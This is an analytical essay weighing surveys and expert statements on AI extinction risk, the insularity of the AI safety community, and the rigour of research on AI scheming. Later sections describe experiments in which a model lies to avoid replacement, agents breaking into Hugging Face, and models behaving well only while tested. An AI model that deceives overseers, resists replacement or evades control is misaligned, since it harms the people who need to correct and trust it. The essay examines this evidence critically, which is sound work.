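The answers are inconsistent. People asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher figures than people asked about extinction from AI of any kind, which includes loss of control and so can't be less likely. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap between randomly assigned groups. Naming a way for the disaster to happen probably makes it easier to imagine.

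Karger and colleagues found a far bigger effect of wording in 2023. They showed some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". These people put the risk from AI nearly a million times lower than others did. Grace, defending the surveys in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*, replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5.

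Grace says respondents could have been thinking of either human extinction or a permanent loss of human power, and she suspects that extinction accounts for only a small part of the 5% figure. Quoting the survey as "a 5% chance that AI kills everyone" therefore overstates the result.

AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics much sooner than the same researchers had predicted. They also gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same odds for every occupation at 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Their 5% estimate doesn't come from a worked-out model of the future.

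AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though its own 2023 round was much larger. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It isn't only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid").

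Researchers became somewhat more worried between 2023 and 2024, but the doubling of the median overstates the change. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more respondents choose 10%. Across the three wordings of the question, 51% gave a chance of at least 10% in 2024, compared with 41% to 51% in 2023, depending on the wording.

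The spread of answers matters as much as the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that outsiders who would normally trust an expert consensus don't have one here. (Mechanize, the company behind the essay on unfalsifiable doom, sponsored his post.) He is right that there is no consensus. But about a quarter of the researchers gave 25% or more, so sceptics are wrong to say that experts dismiss the danger. The median of 10% also contradicts advocates who say that experts expect the catastrophe.

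### Who stayed away?

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey. He told *Scientific American* that many of the questions reflected the point of view of people who already feared existential risk. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Dietterich pointed out that not every researcher accepts this, and he thought almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions.

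The three questions about extinction did not ask respondents to assume that such a machine would exist. The complaint is fair about a fourth question, which asked them to make that assumption and rate how good or bad the machine's effects would be. The median chance given there for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, and the answers to the extinction questions were as high or higher.

His refusal raises a harder problem. If researchers who dislike a survey's premise ignore the invitation, the respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole. Grace gives several reasons to think this effect is small. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents were offered $50, which gave unconcerned people a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because they disliked the questions.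 In 2022 she also sent invitations under different logos, including Oxford's and MIRI's, and saw no clear effect on who replied. In the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most demographic groups responded at similar rates.

Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no cause to promote, and their median was also 5%, so it is very unlikely that committed activists produced the result. But these respondents also have the least expertise to offer. The group included people who answered "I can't remember thinking about this." A number that such a person produces in a few seconds would probably be much the same whether or not AI was dangerous, so by Goldman's reasoning it is weak evidence about the danger.

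The result could also be off because 85% of those surveyed never answered. Suppose that 45% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, but that those who didn't answer were half as likely to. The true share would then be about 26%, which is much lower but still about one researcher in four.

Grace's modest claim for the survey holds up. Thousands of researchers have now answered, and a large share of them are at least a little worried about extinction. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax.

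### Why only 3% put extinction first

The competing figure comes from a University College London survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 researchers with papers in an open online archive to take part. The survey covered a broader group than AI Impacts' did, including scientists who merely use AI in their work and social scientists who study it. It asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer.

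Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, read the answers and assigned each to as many as three of about 50 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by careless or mistaken use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, and "alignment and control" got 4.0%.

Karanam's own account of the survey is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey can't support that conclusion, because researchers had to pick one worry and weren't asked whether they were concerned about extinction.

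Two surveys of the same researchers can produce results that seem to conflict but are both accurate. Suppose 100 researchers each give a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and a 60% chance that criminals and governments will do serious harm with it within ten years. If AI Impacts asked them for the probability of extinction, the median would be 5%. If University College London asked them for their single greatest worry, 97 might well say misuse and three extinction.

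Some AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts share the groups' concern. In 2024, 46% of respondents said that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 83% said the same of AI's help in spreading false information. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was 10%.

A sceptic can still ask whether researchers believe their own estimates. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, more than almost any form of misuse could cause, so someone who fully believed that figure might be expected to make extinction their top concern. Perhaps researchers worry most about near-term problems they can do something about, or perhaps many of them entered 5% without believing it very firmly. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

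Karanam's choice of categories also matters. "Disempowerment", "advanced AI" and "safety" were separate headings, and one answer under "safety" reads "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." Adding those three to existential risk and alignment gives at most 12%, which would be the largest single worry. But the other worries would have to be grouped just as broadly, and nearly 25% of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse.

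O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts asking researchers for probabilities. They think this treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The first criticism is a good one, given how those researchers' predictions about mathematics turned out. The second is less convincing, because the AI Impacts answers range from 0 to 100%, and a question that allows only one worry hides what people think of the others.

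The two teams have also argued about response rates, and their figures need care:

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | AI Impacts, 2024 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| Gave any answer | 15% | 10% | 7.6% |
| Counted in the results | 2,778 | 1,580 | 4,260 |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar | Same | Greatest worry, in the person's own words |
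| Result | Median 5% (10% in one wording) | Median 10% | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |

The 7.6% that O'Donovan and colleagues report is the share of people invited who started the survey. Only 5,318 people finished it, about 5.3% of those invited. AI Impacts gives the survey's response rate as 4%, which is roughly the share whose answers were used in the analysis, and compares this with 15% for its own survey, which counts everybody who answered any question. Measured the same way, AI Impacts still had the higher rate, but the gap is smaller, at 15% against 7.6% for starting and 14% against 5.3% for finishing. AI Impacts also criticizes O'Donovan and colleagues for discarding a fifth of the completed surveys, though they explain that they kept only those whose respondents had ticked a consent form. They did not pay respondents, and they admit that the people who replied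 are unlikely to represent the whole field.

Both samples seem to include too few people from AI companies, which a higher response rate wouldn't fix. About 77% of the London respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and AI Impacts thinks its 2024 round had too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Both surveys were also done in 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

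### How much of the argument do they accept?

A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still reject much of MIRI's reasoning. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about some of the steps in that reasoning. The median respondent gave about even odds that, once AI could do nearly all research, technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years. Just over half called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

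Respondents rated how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of 11 traits by 2043, such as finding unexpected ways to reach a goal. The median respondent rated only one trait, taking actions to gain power, as less likely than not. That trait is central to MIRI's case.

When asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of the researchers said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Since more than half of all respondents also gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 5% chance, quite a few must hold both opinions. They may think the public is worried about the wrong things, or they may not have noticed the tension between the two opinions.

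Researchers' concern has also not led most of them to support the groups' main demand. In 2024 they split almost evenly on which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. The share choosing slower was 35% a year earlier, so it barely changed while the median risk estimate doubled. Only 9% wanted development to go much slower, up from 5%, whereas PauseAI and MIRI want it to stop. Researchers gave much wider support to safety research, which 72% wanted society to prioritise more.

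A smaller survey suggests that many researchers don't know the argument they are judging. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that power would help an AI achieve almost any goal. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

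Advocates take this to mean that people become worried once they understand the case. It could equally mean that people who find the case silly don't bother to learn its vocabulary. Similarly, the people who know the most about homeopathic remedies are probably the most likely to believe in them. Separating the two explanations would require teaching the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers and then asking the whole group for their estimates.

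At the other extreme are people who work on AI risk for a living. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related work, all attending the same summit, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. These figures are poor evidence about the size of the risk, because the respondents chose the field out of worry and only those who agreed to make their answers public are included. Even so, the estimate from MIRI's research leadership, more than 90%, is far above the median of its own allies.

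### The famous names

Surveys count every researcher's answer equally, whereas the advocacy groups mostly quote famous researchers. Their most useful document is still the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which many professors and company heads signed. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, also signed it, but within days he wrote on his blog that the headlines had surprised him because he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, was a danger to take seriously without panicking.

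The sentence does contain the word "extinction", so Schneier was reading it loosely. But if someone who reads contracts and protocols for a living signed it on that understanding, other signatories may have done the same. The list shows that hundreds of experts were willing to sign a statement that mentions extinction, but not how many of them expected it or thought it more than 1% likely.

In September 2026 several prominent people went further. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic alarmed Congress and who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton then told the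 BBC that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Hinton's 10% was a comment on Hubinger's figure, which was already in the news, so the two are not independent estimates. Hinton's agreement is still some evidence, since he could have called the figure absurd. Hubinger used to work at MIRI, so he is less useful as a check on its views, though he has seen far more of the newest systems than its staff have.

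Yoshua Bengio, who gives fewer numbers, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that AI models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", and he has described the current path as Russian roulette. He and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are badly mistaken. All three won for the same work on neural networks, so the prize isn't evidence of who is right about extinction.

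For years, Paul Christiano thought that MIRI exaggerated the danger. In September 2026, he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His change of mind is more informative than another warning from Yudkowsky because he had resisted the more alarming view when it would have been easy to adopt it. But "meaningful" could mean 3% or 30%, and he was talking about losing control, which need not kill everyone.

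Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Both big surveys mostly missed these employees. Many AI company employees also own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, and people seldom exaggerate a danger when doing so could cost them money. But the companies employ many thousands of people, and nobody knows how many of those who didn't sign had read the letter and disagreed. The letter also asks for the ability to slow down, which someone might want as a precaution while thinking extinction very unlikely. It supports Coxon's claim that worry is common inside the companies, but not his claim about what most of his former colleagues believe.

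### Do most experts see no scientific support for imminent danger?

Some news reports in autumn 2026 reassured readers that most experts see no scientific support for the idea that AI is an imminent danger. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of experts that question, so the claim has to be inferred from answers to other questions.

Most researchers almost certainly don't expect AI to wipe out humanity in the next few years. A researcher who gives extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance, with no time limit, thinks there is a 90% chance that it will never happen. Hubinger said that the risk from today's models remained low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, and his 10% estimate is about systems that nobody has built yet.

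People can think a disaster is unlikely and still see good reason for concern. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing would close it, even though it would probably stand. Saying only that most experts see no imminent danger leaves out that half the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 about the next five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about AI's biggest risk") reports that 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity in that time, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not plausible at all. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll,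 says that more than half wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. That is a much larger share than in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. The difference may reflect the events of 2026, or only which researchers chose to answer. Even with a random sample of 103, the 63% who found the risk at least somewhat plausible could be off by about nine points either way.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a larger exercise from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a greater than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. However, their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005. In Delphi studies like this one, experts normally see one another's answers between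 rounds, which helps them correct mistakes but makes their agreement less independent.

So these studies contradict the reassuring claim only if "danger" includes harm far short of extinction. On extinction, the strongest part of the claim is the phrase "scientific support". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they resemble religious ones. Hubinger presented his 10% estimate as a personal view, and a sceptic's near-zero estimate is no better tested.

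In the same report, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, disputed a specific extinction scenario, in which an AI designs a lethal virus and gets it made. He compared this to building a Lego model without instructions, where the sequence, temperature and surroundings all have to be right and one misplaced piece brings down the whole thing. If making such a virus were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too.

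Soares told Scripps News that an AI able to improve itself might not need a human accomplice, because it could make its own life forms in an automated laboratory. This would explain who does the work, but it doesn't address Xing's point that most attempts would fail. How far greater intelligence can replace trial and error in biology remains in dispute. Hardly anyone has polled virologists and drug developers, who know more about this than most of the AI researchers in these surveys.

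## Does a close-knit community make the evidence less reliable?

The people who study extinction risk full time form a small community that does not include most AI researchers and virologists. Many of its members read the same forums, share funders and are friends. If they hold the same view because they learned it from the same people, then by Goldman's reasoning, agreement among ten of them is little more evidence than the opinion of one. They may also overlook the same mistakes, since nobody in the community has much reason to look for them.

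### How the community produces its experts

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, examines this community's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge, which is what "epistemic culture" means. The researchers asked how members came to hold their views, not whether the views were true. In a 2024 episode of the podcast Overthink, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said they began with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the now disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to see who did this kind of work. A talk page from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists the four activities they went on to analyse: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

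They argue that these activities build the community and produce its knowledge at the same time, so that each strengthens the other. Career advice is the clearest example. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours told readers that AI safety was important, tractable and neglected, and ran a job board for them. The recruits had mostly studied subjects such as computing, engineering, mathematics or physics, and they read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Some then wrote forum posts and papers, which the next recruits read. Forecasts can reinforce themselves in the same way, because a prediction that AGI is five years away makes the work look urgent, and people who join for that reason may go on to make forecasts. A prize competition can bring in outsiders, but the funder chooses the question and the judges.

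Much of this is true of any discipline. Economics departments also recruit students, give them a standard reading list and help them find jobs. Ahmed and colleagues give a reason to expect that people in AI safety would agree whether or not they were right. That makes the agreement weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that the shared view is wrong.

Ahmed's more damaging point in the interview was that the community defines AI safety so loosely that it is hard to name specific successes, or any measurable sign that systems have become safer. Without an agreed measure of success, a field can keep growing on its members' enthusiasm even if it achieves little. She also wondered what people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years would say once that time had passed, which will be in 2027 at the earliest.

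When somebody posted the paper's abstract on LessWrong, it drew three comments, none of which addressed the argument. Two were about how hard it was to read and included a complaint that it never stated its main point. In the third, the poster explained that somebody else had written the paper. MIRI gave a long and candid reply to Karnofsky's 2012 review, but he advised donors and had posted his criticism on LessWrong in a style its readers were used to. Three comments are too few to show that the community ignores its critics, but they suggest that an academic paper about the forum reaches its members less easily than a forum post does.

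Academic critics belong to a community too. Ahmed and colleagues published in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the issue's introduction argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. If that is right, peer review at a mainstream computer science conference isn't a neutral test either.

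### Votes, invitations and acquaintances

LessWrong's moderators check every newcomer's first contribution for quality and fit with the site's standards, according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*. After that, users vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes of established users count for more. Suppose ten newcomers vote against a post with one point each, and three veterans vote for it with six points each. The post ends with a score of 8, although most voters disliked it. This system is sensible if the veterans earned their influence by being right, but not if they earned it by writing what the forum already believed. Many members also have similar jobs and ethical views. In one survey, 56.5% worked in computing, and 63.9% accepted consequentialism, the view that an action is right or wrong because of its results.

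The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people only once existing members trust them. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the forum's moderators don't consider a professional job in AI alignment sufficient, and suggest that applicants earn trust by posting good work on LessWrong. Hiring can work similarly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. This is true in other fields too, but in AI safety the acquaintances are sometimes housemates or romantic partners as well as colleagues. A member who reaches an unwelcome conclusion may therefore risk personal relationships as well as professional standing.

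Outsiders can still join the field. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced mentors, rose about twentyfold in the three years to 2025. But the mentors already work in the field, so the programme increases the number of people in it faster than the range of views.

The differences from peer review are easiest to see one step at a time:

| Step | Forum | Peer review at a machine-learning conference |
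|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Moderators check a newcomer's first post, and the Alignment Forum requires members' trust | Anyone may submit a paper |
| Who judges | Any user who cares to, with regulars' votes counting for more | A few researchers chosen by the organisers |
| What the judges know about the author | Username, past posts and score | Often nothing, because many conferences hide names |
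| Time taken | Hours or days | About three months at the fastest |
| What readers see | The comments, the score and the author's replies | Often only the accepted paper |
| Commonest failure | Popular opinions win votes from people who share them | Tired, unpaid reviewers read carelessly |

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, openly rejects part of the academic ideal. In a Twitter argument with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic AI safety researcher, he said he would judge ideas partly by their author's reputation, books and conversations, because all of these are evidence of what the author means. The argument began when Hadfield-Menell wrote that the forum seemed designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. LessWrong reprinted the exchange as *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic...*.

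Hadfield-Menell's main example was his own work with Stuart Russell on "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", a mathematical model of a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both succeed only if the person gets what they want, but only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it by watching and has a reason to accept correction. He meant the model as a precise language for describing alignment problems that people could probably solve. He says forum regulars attacked it as a failed solution to the whole problem.

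Habryka replied that LessWrong had published more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments on the idea, and that he had personally spent over 50 hours on it. He blamed the confusion on Russell for presenting the idea to the public in much bolder terms, and pointed out that Hadfield-Menell had never posted a correction on the site. Lawrence Chan, who had worked at Russell's research centre, thought the forum had engaged with the idea a great deal but not very charitably, and guessed that the typical commenter hadn't read the paper. But he added that academic reviewers had made the same mistake, and had harshly criticised a later paper from the centre because they mistook a way of analysing problems for an algorithm.

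Peer reviewers therefore read this work no more carefully than the forum's readers did. The consequences for Hadfield-Menell were different, though. The paper remained in the literature for anyone to use, but he says that for about five years he had to argue about the forum's version of it in almost every first conversation with a LessWrong researcher, and he eventually kept his distance.

He also described an economist who posted a paper on the forum that could be taken to mean alignment was easier than Yudkowsky thought. Commenters attacked its assumptions, and as far as Hadfield-Menell knows, the economist never worked on alignment again. Hadfield-Menell wouldn't identify the person, so Habryka doubted that the story was a fair account. If people often leave this way, their departures distort the community's opinion without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 50 researchers think alignment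 is very hard and 50 don't, and half of the second group leave because they feel unwelcome. The share who think it very hard rises from 50% to 67%, and an outsider who compared the two figures would see a growing consensus.

### Why so much work stays on the forums

David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, is sympathetic to the field. *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, an interview from his time at Cambridge, describes a research group that focused on aligning deep learning systems. In *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023), he recounted that when he urged safety researchers outside universities to publish at machine-learning conferences, they told him everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. When he pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, they said they didn't know how to write such papers. When he suggested learning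 or hiring help, they said they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

Krueger concluded that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can read and assess. He also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing acts as a moat. Anyone who wants to work on the subject has to go to the people inside, and no better-trained rival comes along to show that their work is wrong. He later explained that he was describing the effect of their behaviour, not accusing anyone of planning it.

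Several commenters thought the moat didn't exist. Forum posts are free and often easier to read than academic papers, which may be behind a paywall. One reader objected to tying funding to publication, because thousands of researchers already worked under that condition. Another commenter, who had worked on alignment full time for two years, thought that preparing work for conferences could cut some people's useful research by half or more. This person also discussed papers with the neuroscientists who had written them, and sometimes heard that only the referees and the authors' close collaborators had read the paper so carefully. That is good evidence that someone can engage with a field without publishing in its journals. But a commenter who wrote for both the forum and academic outlets replied that few people in the community were so energetic. They thought reviewers would quickly find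 that some of the forum's "actual progress" repeated earlier research or hadn't been thought through.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, have complained that newcomers to this subject reinvent existing methods because they ignore mainstream conferences. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the surge of interest in it misguided, and attributed it to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. His criticism suggests that research in the field can follow fashion, but also that not all of its leading figures do.

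The defenders make a stronger case when they criticise peer review itself. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Reviewers are unpaid, and so many overworked academics have handed the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published a condemnation of the practice. Machine-learning researchers of every kind now post papers online before peer review, so the safety community is less unusual than a comparison with medicine or physics would suggest.

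However, the argument from speed is partly circular. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explained that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. That is reasonable if the forecast is right, but the forecast is one of the claims outside reviewers would want to check. The people most confident in it therefore have the most reason to skip review.

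Posting a properly written paper to a public archive without waiting for a journal would avoid most of the delay. Krueger's supporters recommended this as a minimum, and one of them noticed that the community had moved in that direction in the two years after his post.

Work done inside AI companies has a different problem, because the company may screen it for bad publicity. A former OpenAI employee described a large policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications, and said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. If so, a company's silence about a danger is weak evidence that the danger doesn't exist, and a company paper that does report one deserves extra weight because it was published despite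 this screening.

### The lesson of the ape-language studies

Researchers in the 1970s tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan, and some people took this for an invented word. Sceptics pointed out that she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. Columbia University psychologist Herbert Terrace raised another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and at first believed that Nim was making sentences. But when he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made, or running through signs until he got a reward. Terrace's 1979 report of this result changed many people's minds about ape language research.

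Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, and colleagues argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI "scheming" risked repeating the mistake. Scheming means that an AI secretly pursues goals its makers don't want while appearing to cooperate. They objected to anecdotes, missing control conditions, and interpretations that read human motives into a model's behaviour. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they also wrote that a small set of overlapping authors had produced most of the papers and belonged to a tight-knit community which had long argued that AGI could be near. They thought that most of these researchers were sincerely worried, and therefore likely to over-interpret signs of "rogue" behaviour. Sigal Samuel of Vox explained that Summerfield and colleagues asked for more rigour because they took the danger seriously.

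A single transcript of a model lying shows that it can lie, but not how often it does. A researcher who runs a test a thousand times and reports only the most alarming result misleads readers, even if that result is accurate.

Suppose researchers tell a model to do whatever it takes to achieve its goal, then let it discover that its makers plan to replace it, and it lies to them in 12 of 100 trials. The researchers might conclude that it lied to save itself. To check, they could run a control, which is the same test without the threat of replacement. If the model still lied in 11 of 100 trials, the threat would have made almost no difference, and the instruction to do whatever it takes would be the more likely cause. If it lied only once, the self-preservation explanation would be much stronger.

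Even a well-controlled result leaves open how to describe the model's behavior. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers. A model placed in a scene from such a story might continue the plot without having any lasting aim of its own, much as Nim repeated his teachers' signs. Someone who already expects AIs to scheme will find it natural to write that the model "wanted" to survive. The danger may be real either way, since an AI with access to real computers still does damage if it acts out a story about sabotage, but MIRI's argument depends on the AI having a lasting aim.

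Overlapping authorship makes all three faults harder to catch. If the same people design five experiments with the same unnoticed flaw in the instructions, the five results together are little stronger evidence than one. By Goldman's formula, a second experiment designed by a researcher who expects to find nothing adds much more evidence.

AI experiments are easier to check than the ape experiments were. Few people could repeat Terrace's sessions with Nim, whereas a sceptic can run a published test on a publicly available model in an afternoon, change one sentence in the instructions and report what happens. AI researchers can therefore correct one another much faster than the ape researchers could, provided that they publish their full instructions and all their results, and that companies keep older models available.

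The Hugging Face break-in also provided evidence from outside the community. Researcher bias can't explain it, because the victim discovered it and neither company had anything to gain from finding a rogue AI. Critics can therefore no longer say that all the evidence came from scenarios staged by worried researchers. Their complaint about interpretation still stands, since agents that had learned to cheat would act much the same as agents with secret plans of their own. Telling the two apart still requires the controlled experiments that Summerfield and colleagues asked for.

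### Safety and ethics, side by side

AI ethics researchers, who study the present harms of AI, should be well placed to notice the safety community's blind spots. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written papers with whom.

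They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Their figures imply that out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If people had chosen partners without regard to camp, about 49 would have been mixed. The few links between the camps are also fragile, because 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of them.

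Any two specialisms would probably show more separation than chance predicts, so this result doesn't prove that safety and ethics are unusually hostile. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both sides, which makes the division look less sharp. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, so they couldn't count most of the work that Krueger was complaining about. Including it might well have made the safety side look more isolated.

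Criticism from ethics researchers is valuable because it is independent of the safety community, but some of it may come from people who have rarely had to discuss the technical arguments with those who make them. Agreement between the two camps counts for more than agreement within either, because they have read different work and worry about different harms, so they are less likely to have taken their views from each other. Roytburg and Miller say that both object to companies developing AI without constraints. That shared judgement supports rules for AI companies, but not the forecast of extinction, on which the camps mostly disagree.

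A field can be misled by relying on too few methods, as well as by working with too narrow a circle of colleagues. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Nearly everyone valued research on human subjects, but technical researchers valued it less than others did and collaborated less across disciplines. Only 32 respondents were technical researchers, and many participants came through one conference that welcomes both groups, so the real gap could be wider.

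Bo and colleagues describe a neighbouring field where engineers built tools to explain an AI's decisions, assuming that explanations would help people use it well. Experiments with users later found that explanations could make people rely on the AI too much and decide worse. The extinction argument contains similar assumptions about people, such as how easily an AI could manipulate its overseers and how quickly staff would notice something wrong. Computer scientists can't settle these assumptions by testing models alone.

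### Could an advocacy group meet a stricter standard?

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes rules for making AI safety and alignment research more trustworthy. He argues that one success is enough to show that a system can do something, but no number of successful tests can fully establish that it will never do something terrible, especially if it might behave well only while people are testing it. He therefore thinks alignment research needs higher standards than ordinary AI research.

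Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and one released enough material to count as transparent. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers in the sample, the share of all alignment papers that cite such a check could be above zero, and Navaie puts its upper limit at 27.8%. If the share were 28%, a random sample of ten would contain none about 4% of the time (0.72^10 ≈ 0.04).

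The finding is weaker than it looks because Navaie scored the papers alone. Replications also usually appear after the paper they test, so a new paper can seldom cite one. He also says replications are uncommon in mainstream AI. The pilot supports his call for more checking, but it doesn't show that alignment researchers check less than other AI researchers.

Navaie's code has eight principles, and scorers give a piece of research 0, 1 or 2 on each. In a trial on eight papers, the scorers' agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. People can therefore apply the code consistently, though nobody yet knows whether papers with high scores turn out to be right more often. He wrote it for researchers, but most of it could apply to advocacy groups:

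| Principle | What it asks for | How advocacy groups would fare |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Register hypotheses in advance; release code and data | Feasible for Palisade Research's experiments; MIRI's central argument has little data to release |
| Integrity | Report failures; disclose funding and conflicts of interest | Feasible for all; MIRI has already announced that its research failed |
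| Proportional claims | Match the strength of a claim to measured support | Very hard for a 90% chance of extinction |
| Adversarial checking | Commission at least one hostile, independent replication | Feasible for experiments and forecasting models |
| Care of shared materials | Maintain datasets and models that others can use | Mostly irrelevant to campaigners |
| Organised scepticism | Publish critics' reports beside the original | Cheap for any group |
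| Accounting for uncertainty | Keep an updated list of unknowns; report forecasting accuracy | The AI Futures Project comes closest |
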